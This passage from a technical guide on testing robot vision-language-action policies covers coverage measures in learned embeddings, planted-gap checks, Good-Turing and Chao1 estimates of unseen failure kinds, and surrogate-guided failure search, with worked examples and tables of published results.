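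A tester can check for this easily in simulation by shifting the reported gripper height by a few centimetres, leaving the scene and the arm unchanged, and comparing the paths. If the policy outputs relative motions and can see the target clearly, a large change in path suggests that it relies too much on the reading. The tester should also move the table itself, because a false reading creates an input that a working robot may never produce.

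### Coverage lapses when the policy changes

Retraining changes the policy's actions and therefore the states it visits. The list of start settings and the demonstrations stay the same, but the count of visited states applies only to the version of the policy on which it was measured.

Jung and Park trained nine policies from the same base model with different data mixtures and camera inputs. From the same starting pose, their success rates ranged from 15% to 95%. Two of the nine had the same overall success rate, 61.5%, but from another pose one succeeded in 85% of runs and the other in 20%. If a developer replaced the first with the second, the average would not change, but her old results for that pose would greatly overstate the new policy's success rate.

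Suppose the old policy reached 1,000 of the 1,917 phase cells and the new one reaches 1,050, with 800 in common. Coverage appears to have risen from 52% to 55%, but the old rollouts contain no evidence for 250 of the new policy's cells. The old evidence for the 800 shared cells is out of date, because the new policy may act differently in them. Combining both sets of rollouts would give 1,250 cells, or 65%, which is not the coverage of either policy.

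The same problem arises without conventional retraining. Executing 25 motions per chunk instead of one leaves the weights unchanged but changes when the policy observes the scene, and a new gripper or a stiffer controller changes how the arm responds. The method in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* updates the policy during deployment to compensate for errors in the robot's movements, so the deployed policy gradually diverges from the one the tester measured.

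A coverage record should therefore identify the weights, the chunk length, the controller settings and the robot. If any of these changes, the tester can rerun the same start settings and disturbances, recount the visited cells and contact transitions, and discard the old count. If the robot keeps learning in service, the tester must either freeze the policy between tests or limit how much it may change before retesting.

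## Measuring coverage in a learned embedding space

A list of factors omits any that nobody thought to name. An encoder, a network that turns an image or a sentence into a vector, lets developers measure coverage without such a list. A developer could encode 10,000 photographs of home kitchens and her own test images, then look for kitchens whose vectors are far from those of every test image. She doesn't have to measure the light or label the objects, so annotation errors can't affect the result. EASA's principal-component plots are a simple version of this idea.

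### Neighbours and clusters

Nearest-neighbour coverage needs a reference set, such as the 10,000 photographs. Around each reference point, the tester draws a ball that just reaches its kth nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Coverage is the share of reference points whose ball contains a test point:

coverage = (number of points xᵢ with a test point closer than rₖ(xᵢ)) / N

Here N is the number of reference points and rₖ(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to its kth nearest neighbour. The balls are smaller where the reference points are denser.

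The result depends heavily on k and on the number of tests. Suppose n test points come from the same distribution as the N reference points. A reference point stays uncovered only if its k nearest points from the two sets combined are all reference points, which has a probability of about (N/(N + n))ᵏ. With 10,000 points in each set, the expected coverage is 50% for k = 1 and 97% for k = 5. With only 100 tests and k = 5, it is about 5%, even though the tests are representative. The tester should therefore compare her score with the expected coverage, since a score far below it suggests that the tests miss part of the reference distribution.

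Images from the same rollout resemble one another, so 100 rollouts with 20 images each don't provide 2,000 independent tests. The arm's movement may also change the picture more than a new cup does. It is safer to compare scenes using only the first image of each rollout, then compare later images separately for each phase of the task.

Cluster coverage is easier to interpret. An algorithm such as k-means divides the reference points into groups of similar images, and coverage is the share of groups that contain at least one test. The tester can look at the images in an uncovered group to see what is missing. As with any grid, though, the score depends on how finely the tester divides the data.

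Stefani and colleagues point out that other geometric measures also have problems. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses the test points, counts any gaps between them as covered. A measure based on balls of fixed size around the test points depends heavily on the radius chosen and can exceed 100%.

### Combinations of latent factors

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a few numbers, the latent variables, and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. Training pushes the latent variables towards a normal distribution. On handwritten digits, one variable might come to represent the thickness of the strokes, but nobody controls which features the variables represent.

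Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed using these variables as the axes of a grid. Their manifold combination coverage divides each of d variables into k sections of equal probability, which gives kᵈ cells. For a test set A,

coverage = (number of cells that A reaches) / kᵈ

With three sections per variable, the boundaries are at −0.43 and 0.43. An image whose first two variables are −0.9 and 0.1 falls in the low section of the first variable and the middle section of the second.

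The researchers trained a VAE with eight latent variables on MNIST and divided each variable's range into three sections, which makes 6,561 cells. They then encoded 280,000 digits from a larger collection. Images of a single digit covered 14% to 30% of the cells, and images of all ten digits covered 84%. Neuron coverage, which counts the activated units inside the network under test, was about 73% in every case, so it barely changed when nine of the ten digits were missing.

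The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, therefore counts combinations of a few variables at a time. The measure, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), works as follows:

1. A detector discards images that are too unlike the training data.
2. A VAE encodes the rest, and the tester drops latent variables that hardly vary between images.
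3. She divides each remaining variable into sections of equal probability.
4. She counts the t-way combinations that occur and divides by the number possible within a chosen share of the distribution, such as 99.99%.

Most of Dola's experiments used 20 sections per variable and three-way combinations. Six variables form 20 groups of three, each with 20³ = 8,000 combinations, for a total of 160,000 before the fourth step excludes any. The standard MNIST test set of 10,000 digits reached 59% coverage. Dola chose 20 sections to keep the standard test sets below 80% and leave room for improvement. That makes sense in an experiment, but it means 59% is not by itself a sign of poor testing.

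CIT4DNN, from the same work, generates tests instead of measuring existing ones. It builds a covering array of latent sections, picks a point for each row and decodes that point into an image. The resulting suite has 100% coverage by construction. For MNIST, it took 14,658 images, compared with about 100,000 when Dola sampled at random.

This is much harder to do with a robot. At one minute per rollout, 14,658 tests would take ten days, and someone would have to build every scene because the decoder produces only a picture. Giving the picture directly to the policy would test a single decision rather than a whole rollout, because the picture doesn't change when the policy acts.

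Generated pictures may not be valid tests either, a problem that the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) raises about such methods. Byun and Rayadurgam inspected 1,000 generated digits that a classifier had apparently got wrong and accepted only 663 as valid. The rest were too confusing even for people or had the wrong label. Dola counted a failure whenever two networks disagreed about an image. On digits, the networks disagreed about 5% of images from the central 99% of the distribution and 20% of those from a rare outer region. Some of that increase may come from poor pictures, because Dola's main realism checks covered only the central region.

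A suite can also have full coverage in one embedding and low coverage in another. For a set of simulated driving images, Dola used a different encoder and nearest-neighbour coverage with k = 5 to measure how well random images from the generator matched the original test images. The generated images covered 27% of the originals. CIT4DNN can therefore cover every three-way combination in this generator's latent space and still leave most of the original images without a close match.

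### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Dola reports rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of failures a suite reveals. Such high correlations were almost inevitable because each suite consisted of the previous suite plus new images, so neither coverage nor the number of failures could fall. The number of images would have correlated with failures just as well.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl made a fairer comparison in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They built test suites of limited size by going through a large pool of images and keeping only those that raised coverage. The ranges below span three networks per task and, for manifold coverage, two grid sizes.

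| Task | Failures in random suites | Suites chosen by manifold coverage | Images on which the network was least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% |
| Steering a car | 16–17% | 31–65% | 56–78% |

Manifold coverage did worse than random choice on digits and much better on steering. The researchers suggest it helped with steering because the test images were taken in different conditions from the training images, which favours measures that reward novelty. Choosing images by the network's own uncertainty found more failures in both tasks, but it needs a large pool of images and doesn't measure how complete a test suite is.

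Most of these results concern image classifiers. The steering networks predicted an angle from one image at a time, and their predictions didn't change the next image. These results are therefore only weak evidence about VLA policies, whose failures can develop over a whole rollout.

### How full coverage can miss an input

The main objection to these measures is circularity: the encoder defines the differences that coverage is supposed to check. Let E(x) be the vector for input x, and c(v) the cell that contains vector v. For a test set T and a domain X,

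coverage = |{c(E(x)) : x in T}| / |{c(E(x)) : x in X}|

If the embedding E maps inputs x₁ and x₂ to the same vector, they fall in the same cell, however small the cells are. A test suite that contains x₁ can therefore reach 100% coverage without testing x₂. If the two vectors are very close but not identical, smaller cells can separate them, but there would usually be far too many cells to cover.

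In practice, different inputs sometimes have identical embeddings. An encoder that averages the vectors of individual words gives "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" the same embedding. Image encoders can lose detail when they shrink their inputs. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Dola reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels for the VAE, while the classifiers received 224 by 224. If each pixel of a 224 by 224 kitchen image spans 5 mm, each pixel of the reduced image spans 35 mm. A 7 cm mug would be two pixels wide, and its handle might disappear.

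Suppose the reference set has 80 photographs, showing ten cup shapes, each in a clear and an opaque version, at four positions on the bench. The encoder maps the clear and opaque versions of the same scene to points 0.02 apart, and scenes that differ in cup shape or position to points at least 0.5 apart. If the tester divides the photographs into 40 clusters, each will contain both versions of one scene. If she owns only the opaque cups and tests each one in all four positions, she will reach every cluster and can report 100% coverage, even though she has tested no clear cups.

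Nearest-neighbour coverage with k = 5 would also be 100%, because each ball has a radius of at least 0.5. A grid that recorded the material would give 50%. If the policy succeeds with 95% of opaque cups and 30% of clear ones, the success rate estimated from the tests would be 95%, but the actual rate in a home with equal numbers of both would be about 63%.

The policy's own encoder is the worst choice because the coverage measure then merges inputs that the policy can't distinguish. Suppose the policy's action is π(x) = h(E(x)), where E is the encoder and h stands for the layers after it. Two inputs with the same vector then lead to the same action. If the clear and opaque cups have the same vector but require different grips, the policy must get at least one of them wrong, yet the coverage measure counts them as one case.

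The policy's own encoder can still help predict behaviour. If it gives two inputs identical vectors, testing one shows what the policy would command for the other. That command may work for only one of them, since the same grip may hold a plastic cup but drop a glass one. Predictions are less reliable when the vectors are only similar, because later layers can turn a small difference into a large change in motion.

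### Using encoders that the policy does not share

An encoder trained separately from the policy avoids the worst case, but it may still learn from the same data. The VAEs for IDC and manifold combination coverage, for example, learn from the training images of the network under test. If a robot's training data contained no clear cups, a VAE trained on those data might encode a clear cup as an opaque one, or the first step of IDC might discard the image as too unusual. Either way, the list of uncovered combinations might contain nothing that pointed to clear cups. Training the encoder on photographs from the homes where the robot will work would reduce this problem.

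With sections of equal probability, a rare condition can also count as covered without being tested. If there are 20 sections, each contains 5% of the reference images. If one image in 2,000 shows emergency lighting, those images would make up only 1% of a section even if they all fell in the same one, and a test under ordinary light could cover that section.

Several encoders together might preserve distinctions that one of them loses. Suppose each of three encoders loses 20% of the distinctions that matter to the robot. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of the distinctions are lost by all three. But if half of each encoder's losses are common to all three, that figure is at least 10%, and adding more encoders with the same weakness would not bring it below 10%.

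Encoders that learn from similar web data are unlikely to have independent weaknesses. Many general-purpose encoders learn to match images with their captions, and captions rarely mention which way a mug's handle points, a detail that matters to a gripper. Several such encoders may therefore all represent this detail poorly, even if different companies built them. An encoder trained on depth images or robot motions would probably add more information than another trained on captions, although depth cameras have trouble with glass.

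A tester can measure the overlap directly by photographing 200 pairs of scenes, with one relevant attribute different in each pair, and recording which pairs each encoder puts in the same cell. If two encoders each merge 40 pairs, they would have about eight of those pairs in common if their errors were independent. If they have 30 in common, the second encoder separates only ten of the 40 pairs that the first one merged, so their agreement is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

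Encoders with the same weakness can also give different coverage scores. Dola applied four VAEs to each of three image sets and found that the VAEs consistently gave different scores for the same test images. Those that matched the normal distribution most closely generally gave higher scores. A tester can therefore compare which images different encoders leave uncovered, but not their coverage percentages.

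### Tying the embedding to known attributes

Testers can use measured factors to check the embedding without relying on a second encoder. They record the material, light level and object position for a sample of images, then calculate how strongly each factor is associated with the cells. Byun and Rayadurgam did this for digits using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). V was 0.83 for manifold coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage. If V is close to zero for cup material, the embedding's coverage score provides no evidence about clear cups.

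If every cell contains only one image, the cell determines the material perfectly and V is 1, whatever the encoder has learned. The digit experiment had about 50 images per occupied cell. A tester with 500 images should use far fewer cells, then shuffle the material labels and check that V falls sharply.

Some factors, such as an object's mass, don't show in an image, so the tester has to record them herself. She can base her coverage claim on measured factors and use the embedding to look for omissions. If an uncovered cluster contains clear cups, she adds "clear" to the list of materials and tests it.

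Metric learning transforms the embedding to move examples with different labels farther apart. Training on labelled images of clear and opaque cups, for example, could put the two materials in different cells. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tested three such methods on six small tables of 178 to 3,810 rows. They measured whether set-difference coverage, computed over combinations of two, three and four features, distinguished correctly classified examples from misclassified ones.

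The best of the three methods improved on the original features in ten of 18 cases, made no significant difference in five, and did worse in three, all involving data on rice grains. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the transformations were learned from all the data, including the test examples' labels, and the best method was chosen separately for each case. Metric learning also requires someone to name the attribute and label examples of it, which removes part of the reason for using an embedding.

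### The planted-gap test

A tester can check whether an embedding measure would notice a missing attribute by removing one on purpose:

1. Choose an attribute that matters to the robot, before looking at how the encoder represents it.
2. Measure the coverage of the full test set, keeping the reference set or grid fixed throughout.
3. Remove every test with the attribute and measure again.
4. Put those tests back, remove the same number at random, and repeat this several times.
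5. Compare the two drops.

Suppose 40 of 400 tests involve clear cups, and the full set has 82% coverage. Removing 40 tests at random lowers coverage to between 80% and 81%. If removing the 40 clear-cup tests instead lowers it to 74%, the measure detects that clear cups are missing. If coverage falls only to 80.5%, a suite without clear cups would score almost the same as one with them.

Several of Dola's experiments amount to planted-gap tests on images. The images were handwritten digits, small pictures of fashion products, and dSprites, a set of artificial images that each show one simple shape.

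| Images kept | Coverage with the gap | Images added | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning digits | 36% | right-leaning digits | 59% |
| Right-leaning digits | 33% | left-leaning digits | 59% |
| Footwear and bags | 25% | clothes | 57% |
| Clothes | 37% | footwear and bags | 57% |
| Shapes in two of six sizes | 61% | the same shapes in a third size | 71% |

The first four rows don't separate the effect of the missing attribute from the effect of having fewer images. The digit test is also easier than it looks, because Dola found the attribute "leaning" by exploring what the VAE had already learned. A fair test would use an attribute chosen without that knowledge.

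The shape experiment is much stronger because it controls for the number of images. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised coverage from 61% to 71%, while adding more than 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63%. In 585 of 750 comparisons across the shape experiments, adding images with new attribute values raised coverage more than adding many more images with familiar values. Rotation was the exception. Many of the new angles produced no new images, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn.

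The decoder can also help identify what is missing. In a small demonstration by Byun and colleagues, 45 digit images with no 2s or 6s covered 34 of 100 cells. When the researchers decoded points from uncovered cells, some of the images were 2s and 6s, and one was a 0 in an unfamiliar style. An engineer could use such images to decide what to record next, provided the VAE's training data included the missing kind of image.

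Passing the test for one attribute is weak evidence that a measure would pass for others. If a measure registers all ten of the gaps that a tester plants, she can be 95% confident only that it would register at least 74% of gaps of the same kind. This figure also assumes that she drew the ten at random from the attributes that matter, but people tend to choose the ones that are easiest to notice.

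For a robot, the test needs images but no new rollouts. LIBERO-Plus labels its alterations, so a tester could remove every scene with a shifted camera and recalculate coverage. This would show whether the measure detects camera shifts, but not whether the gap in coverage affects a policy.

The robot experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues, which left combinations of objects, containers and buttons out of the training data, come close to providing that second part. The experiments did not measure coverage with an embedding, but a developer could calculate the embedding coverage of each training set and check whether it ranks the sets in the same order as the policies' success rates on unseen tasks.

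## Estimating how much the tests have not yet met

A planted gap can only test for an attribute the tester has already thought of. She can use the number of kinds that appeared only once in her tests to estimate how often the robot will meet a kind of cup, request or failure that nobody has listed.

Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a week of trapping in a forest catches many insect species exactly once, the next insect could easily belong to a species not yet caught. If every species has turned up dozens of times, the survey has probably missed few.

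### Kinds that appear only once

McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse the same ones, for example those at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence had already been used. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

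Suppose a kind of failure has probability p in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent. The chance that n rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The missing mass is the probability that the next rollout shows a kind that has not yet appeared. Its expected value is a sum over all kinds:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a kind appears exactly once in n rollouts is n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single appearance can come in any of the n rollouts. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear once, the expected value of f₁/n is therefore

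Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent. The fraction f₁/n is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, and on average it is too high by at most 1/n. The tester doesn't need to know p or the number of kinds to compute it.

Suppose a tester runs a kitchen robot 1,000 times on tasks drawn at random from real use, and 100 rollouts fail. She sorts the failures into 30 kinds, of which 12 occurred once and six occurred twice. The chance that the next rollout shows a new kind of failure is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Since one rollout in ten fails, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about one in eight.

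The Chao1 estimate uses the same counts to estimate the total number of kinds. If S is the number of kinds seen and f₂ is the number seen twice, the total is at least about

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42

This estimate would be close to the true total if all the rare kinds were equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the total is higher. The 1.2% could come from 12 missing kinds with a probability of 0.1% each, or from 1,200 kinds with a probability of 0.001% each.

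Chao1 is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. Suppose the tester decides that two failures she had labelled as the same kind are different kinds. She now has 31 kinds, of which 14 were seen once and five were seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate rises only to 1.4%, but Chao1 rises from 42 to about 51.

Both estimates work for inputs as well as failures, and applying them to inputs requires no rollouts. If 1,000 logged requests contain 45 object names that appear only once, roughly 4.5% of future requests will use a name that isn't in the log.

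### How accurate the estimate is

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 1,000 rollouts and a δ of 5%, the second term is 29.2 percentage points, so the limit is 30.4%, about 25 times the estimate. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 rollouts. The tester can get a tighter limit without the formula, because the probability of a new kind of failure can't exceed the overall failure rate. With 100 failures in 1,000 rollouts, she can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 12%.

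The typical error is much smaller than this limit. Acharya, Bao and colleagues showed that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.608/n for large samples. For 1,000 rollouts, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a formula for the error based on f₁ and f₂, which is about 0.5 points for the counts in the example. The true figure is therefore probably within about one point of 1.2%, though this range is approximate and not guaranteed.

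Roos, Grünwald and colleagues derived a limit that is stronger for small samples, but a tester who can run more rollouts has a simpler option. She fixes her list of 30 kinds of failure, runs another 1,000 random rollouts, and counts those that show a kind not on the list. If there are 12, she can be 95% confident that the missing mass after the first 1,000 rollouts was below 1.9%. This is an ordinary calculation for a proportion, as is the 299-rollout rule.

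### Software testing as a survey of species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. He treats each input as an individual animal and each path through the code as a species. His main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. The first two Chao1 totals below are calculated from his counts.

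| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 | 5,392 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 | not given |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 | not given |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million | not given |
| Chao1 estimate of all paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

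The 12-hour estimate of the total was probably almost 1,000 paths too high. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since AFL later found nearly 200 more paths than that. One likely reason for these errors is that AFL's inputs aren't independent, because it uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Böhme attributes an early forecasting error to this. Ten minutes into the run, he predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it had executed 83.3%. Across six programs, though, he found that the estimates had reasonably little bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

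Böhme also proposes a way to interpret a run that finds no crashes. A new kind of crash would involve a path that hasn't appeared yet, so the chance of finding any new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash. A robot tester could apply this idea when every rollout succeeds. Counting only kinds of failure would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic, but also counting different ways of succeeding, such as the grip used and the order of contacts, would still provide singletons for the estimate. It is less clear than in software whether these singletons are a good guide to failures.

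The same framework can predict what further testing will reveal. If f₀ is the estimated number of missing kinds, the expected number of new ones in m more rollouts is

f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁/(n·f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

In the kitchen example, f₀ is 12, so another 1,000 rollouts should reveal seven or eight new kinds. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, or 2,000 rollouts here.

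### Completeness of driving scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars face a similar question when they compile a catalogue of traffic scenarios from recorded drives. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to complete a set. They add one hypothetical undiscovered scenario type with an assumed probability, then simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once.

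If there are 45 known types and a hypothetical one that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, 46,561 recordings have a 99% chance of including all 46. A developer who has 50,000 recordings and has found only the 45 known types can therefore be fairly confident that no type this common is missing. For a type ten times rarer, she would need 512,982 recordings.

The assumed probability largely determines these results. When it was well below the probabilities of the known types, the results were almost the same with 15 known types as with 45. Hauer and colleagues concede that the value is hard to choose in advance. Three of their four test distributions were also fictional. Their method puts an upper bound on the probability of any single missing type, whereas Good-Turing estimates the combined probability of all the missing types without an assumed value.

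De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, ask how completely the data describe a known activity, such as braking. They estimate the probability density of its parameters, such as speed, from the recordings. Their measure of completeness is the expected value of

∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx

where f is the true density and f̂ is the estimated one. Since f is unknown, they approximate the error from the data. A low value means that more recordings would hardly change the picture.

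This measure suits quantities such as the gripper's offset from a mug, but it gives little weight to rare values. If the estimate puts zero density on a region where the true density is 0.01, the squared error there is 0.0001. A 10% error where the true density is 0.3 contributes nine times as much over the same width. The completeness of scenario classes is closer to the problem of unseen kinds, but the researchers left it to later work.

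De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) later asked, in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, whether collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) argues that de Gelder's approach, which describes scenarios with predefined tags, can't detect unknown scenarios that fall outside those tags.

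### What counts as a kind of failure

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing or Chao1 to failures in robot manipulation, although the necessary data would often be easy to collect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report the categories and frequencies of failures. Deciding which failures belong to the same category is harder than collecting the data.

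*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) sorts 63 failures into classes, one of which is "other manipulation errors" with three cases. In one, the robot lifted a peg by the wrong end; in another, it picked up a cube again after the cube had slid off its target; and in the third, a container stayed caught between its fingers. If these cases count as one class, no class has exactly one case, so the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is zero. If they count as three classes, the estimate is 3/63, or about 5%.

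The table shows how much the definition could matter for the 100 kitchen failures. The counts are invented, but the first and last rows would be the same in any such example.

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| What went wrong | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 8.5 |
| What went wrong and with which object | 30 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 42 |
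| The same, plus position and light level | 74 | 58 | 10 | 5.8% | 242 |
| Every failure is its own kind | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% | no finite value |

The tester can get any answer from zero up to the overall failure rate by changing how she defines a kind of failure, so she should fix the definition before she looks at the results. A sensible rule is to group failures that the same fix would probably prevent, but this takes judgement because two drops that look similar can have different causes. She should avoid forcing every failure into an existing category. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), for example, labels 611 rollouts with outcomes such as "grasping failure" and "clutter collision". A tester could easily put a new kind of failure into a category as broad as "grasping failure" without noticing that it was new.

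Labelling errors can create false singletons, so the tester should review every kind that appears only once. In the kitchen example, she would have to check just 12 recordings.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to include states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In recordings of people wearing motion sensors, they found 14 states when they counted only activities, 44 when they added the sensor's tilt and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. The estimated share of under-represented states rose each time they defined states more finely. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples.

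However, that 95% measures how thinly the data cover the observed states and doesn't estimate the missing mass. It isn't a Good-Turing estimate, because in their reported results Pal and colleagues use each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives states that never appeared a probability of zero.

They also propose weighting states by the harm they could cause. This would be useful for known failures, since a dropped spoon and a fire otherwise count equally, but nobody can reliably weight a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

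### Which rollouts can go into the estimate

The estimate is valid only if the rollouts are independent samples from the operational distribution. Repeated conditions usually make it too low. If a bent gripper finger causes the same failure 20 times in one afternoon, a kind of failure that might otherwise have appeared once no longer counts as a singleton. The motion-sensor data have a similar problem because each five-second recording overlaps the next by half.

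The tester can reduce this problem by using homes as the unit of sampling. Suppose she ran her 1,000 rollouts in 50 homes, 20 in each, and 21 of the 30 kinds of failure each occurred in only one home. She can then expect about 21/50, or 0.42, new kinds of failure in the next home. The estimate based on rollouts would be only 20 × 1.2%, or 0.24.

Tests chosen by a search for failures can bias the estimate in either direction. A search that keeps testing close to known failures reproduces them and leaves few singletons, while one that rewards novelty produces many. Either way, f₁/n roughly describes the chance that the search will find something new, rather than the chance that a customer will. A covering array causes a similar problem because it includes rare values far more often than they occur in use.

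The tester should therefore keep a random sample separate from her other tests, even though random sampling is inefficient at finding failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that almost all random tests may cover safe cases that provide little information.

The estimate also assumes that the operational distribution stays the same. As Hauer and colleagues point out, collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains. A sample of kitchen tasks from June can't show how often new objects will appear at Christmas. An estimate for failures, like the count of visited states, applies only to the version of the policy that produced the data.

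### When most failures are rare

Finding and fixing failures works well only if a moderate number of kinds account for most failures. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a very large number of rare kinds together have a substantial probability. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrates the difference with two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both complete a billion miles of testing, and the developers fix every kind of surprise they see. The counts of surprises and singletons below are calculated from his figures.

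| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen only once | probably none | about 990 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | very few remain | 1.01 million miles |

Testing makes car A much safer and leaves car B almost unchanged, although both had the same number of surprises. The difference shows up in the number of singletons, the kinds of surprise seen only once. For car B, the Good-Turing estimate is 990 new kinds per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the rate that remains after the fixes. Chao1 is much less reliable here because it depends on the number of kinds seen twice, which would be only about five. With three such kinds,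 it would estimate about 164,000 kinds in total, and with eight, about 62,000.

Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility, and nobody seems to have measured whether robot manipulation failures have one. The many rare categories in the *JoyAI-RA 0.5* videos suggest that household tasks might have a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than a developer can afford.

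Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Retraining a VLA policy on more varied data might remove hundreds of related failures at once, including ones that never appeared in testing, but it might also create new ones. A developer can check by running a fresh random sample of rollouts after retraining. If the overall failure rate has fallen from 10% to 6% but 1.2% of rollouts still show a failure that isn't on her list, she has fixed common failures without reducing the rate of unlisted ones. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that vehicles facing a heavy tail of surprises also have to detect them, so that they can stay safe in situations nobody tested.

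## Searching for failures alongside coverage

A random sample of rollouts can show roughly how much the tests have missed, but random sampling is a slow way to find any particular failure. Suppose the kitchen arm fails in a region that holds 0.05% of the domain, such as a narrow strip of the bench under one band of light. This region has only about a 39% chance of turning up in 1,000 random tests. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 tests.

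Full coverage may not help much in finding failures, because a covered cell can still contain a narrow strip of inputs on which the policy fails. If a tester runs one test at a random point in each of 1,000 equal cells, she has at most a 50% chance of hitting a failure region that fills 0.05% of the input space, which is half the size of a cell. A falsification search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, with the aim of reaching such regions sooner.

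### Choosing tests by distance

Adaptive random testing is a simple way to avoid near-duplicates:

1. Generate a handful of random candidate scenes.
2. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest scene already tested.
3. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, then start again.

Suppose a tester has already placed the mug 10 cm and 50 cm along the bench, and the next candidates are 20, 30 and 85 cm. These are 10, 20 and 35 cm from the nearest tested position, so she tests 85 cm, the farthest. With several factors, she also has to decide how many centimetres count as much as swapping a carrot for a spoon. The method spreads tests out without using information about which ones failed, so it can't concentrate on a weak spot after finding one.

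### Predicting failures with a surrogate

A surrogate is a cheap model that predicts the result of a test before anyone runs it. *FATE-VLA* trains one on the tests run so far, using the object's type, position and orientation as inputs. The surrogate is usually a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The weighted version of the method gives each candidate scene the score

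α · p + (1 − α) · d

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and d is the distance to the nearest tested scene on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight α is i/N at test i of N, capped at 0.85, so the search explores at first and gradually shifts toward predicted failures.

Suppose candidate A has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, while candidate B has p = 0.3 and d = 1. At test 50 of 200, α is 0.25, and B has the higher score, 0.83 to 0.38. At test 170, α is 0.85, and A has the higher score, 0.80 to 0.41. A sorting version of the method instead ranks the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the surrogate predicts will fail.

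The researchers tested four VLA models in simulation on a single task, picking up one of seven objects: a drinks can, a plastic bottle, an aubergine, a carrot, an apple, a spoon or a sponge. Each run had 200 tests, and the table gives the median failure rate over ten runs.

| Model | Random | Distance only | Sorting version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
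| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |

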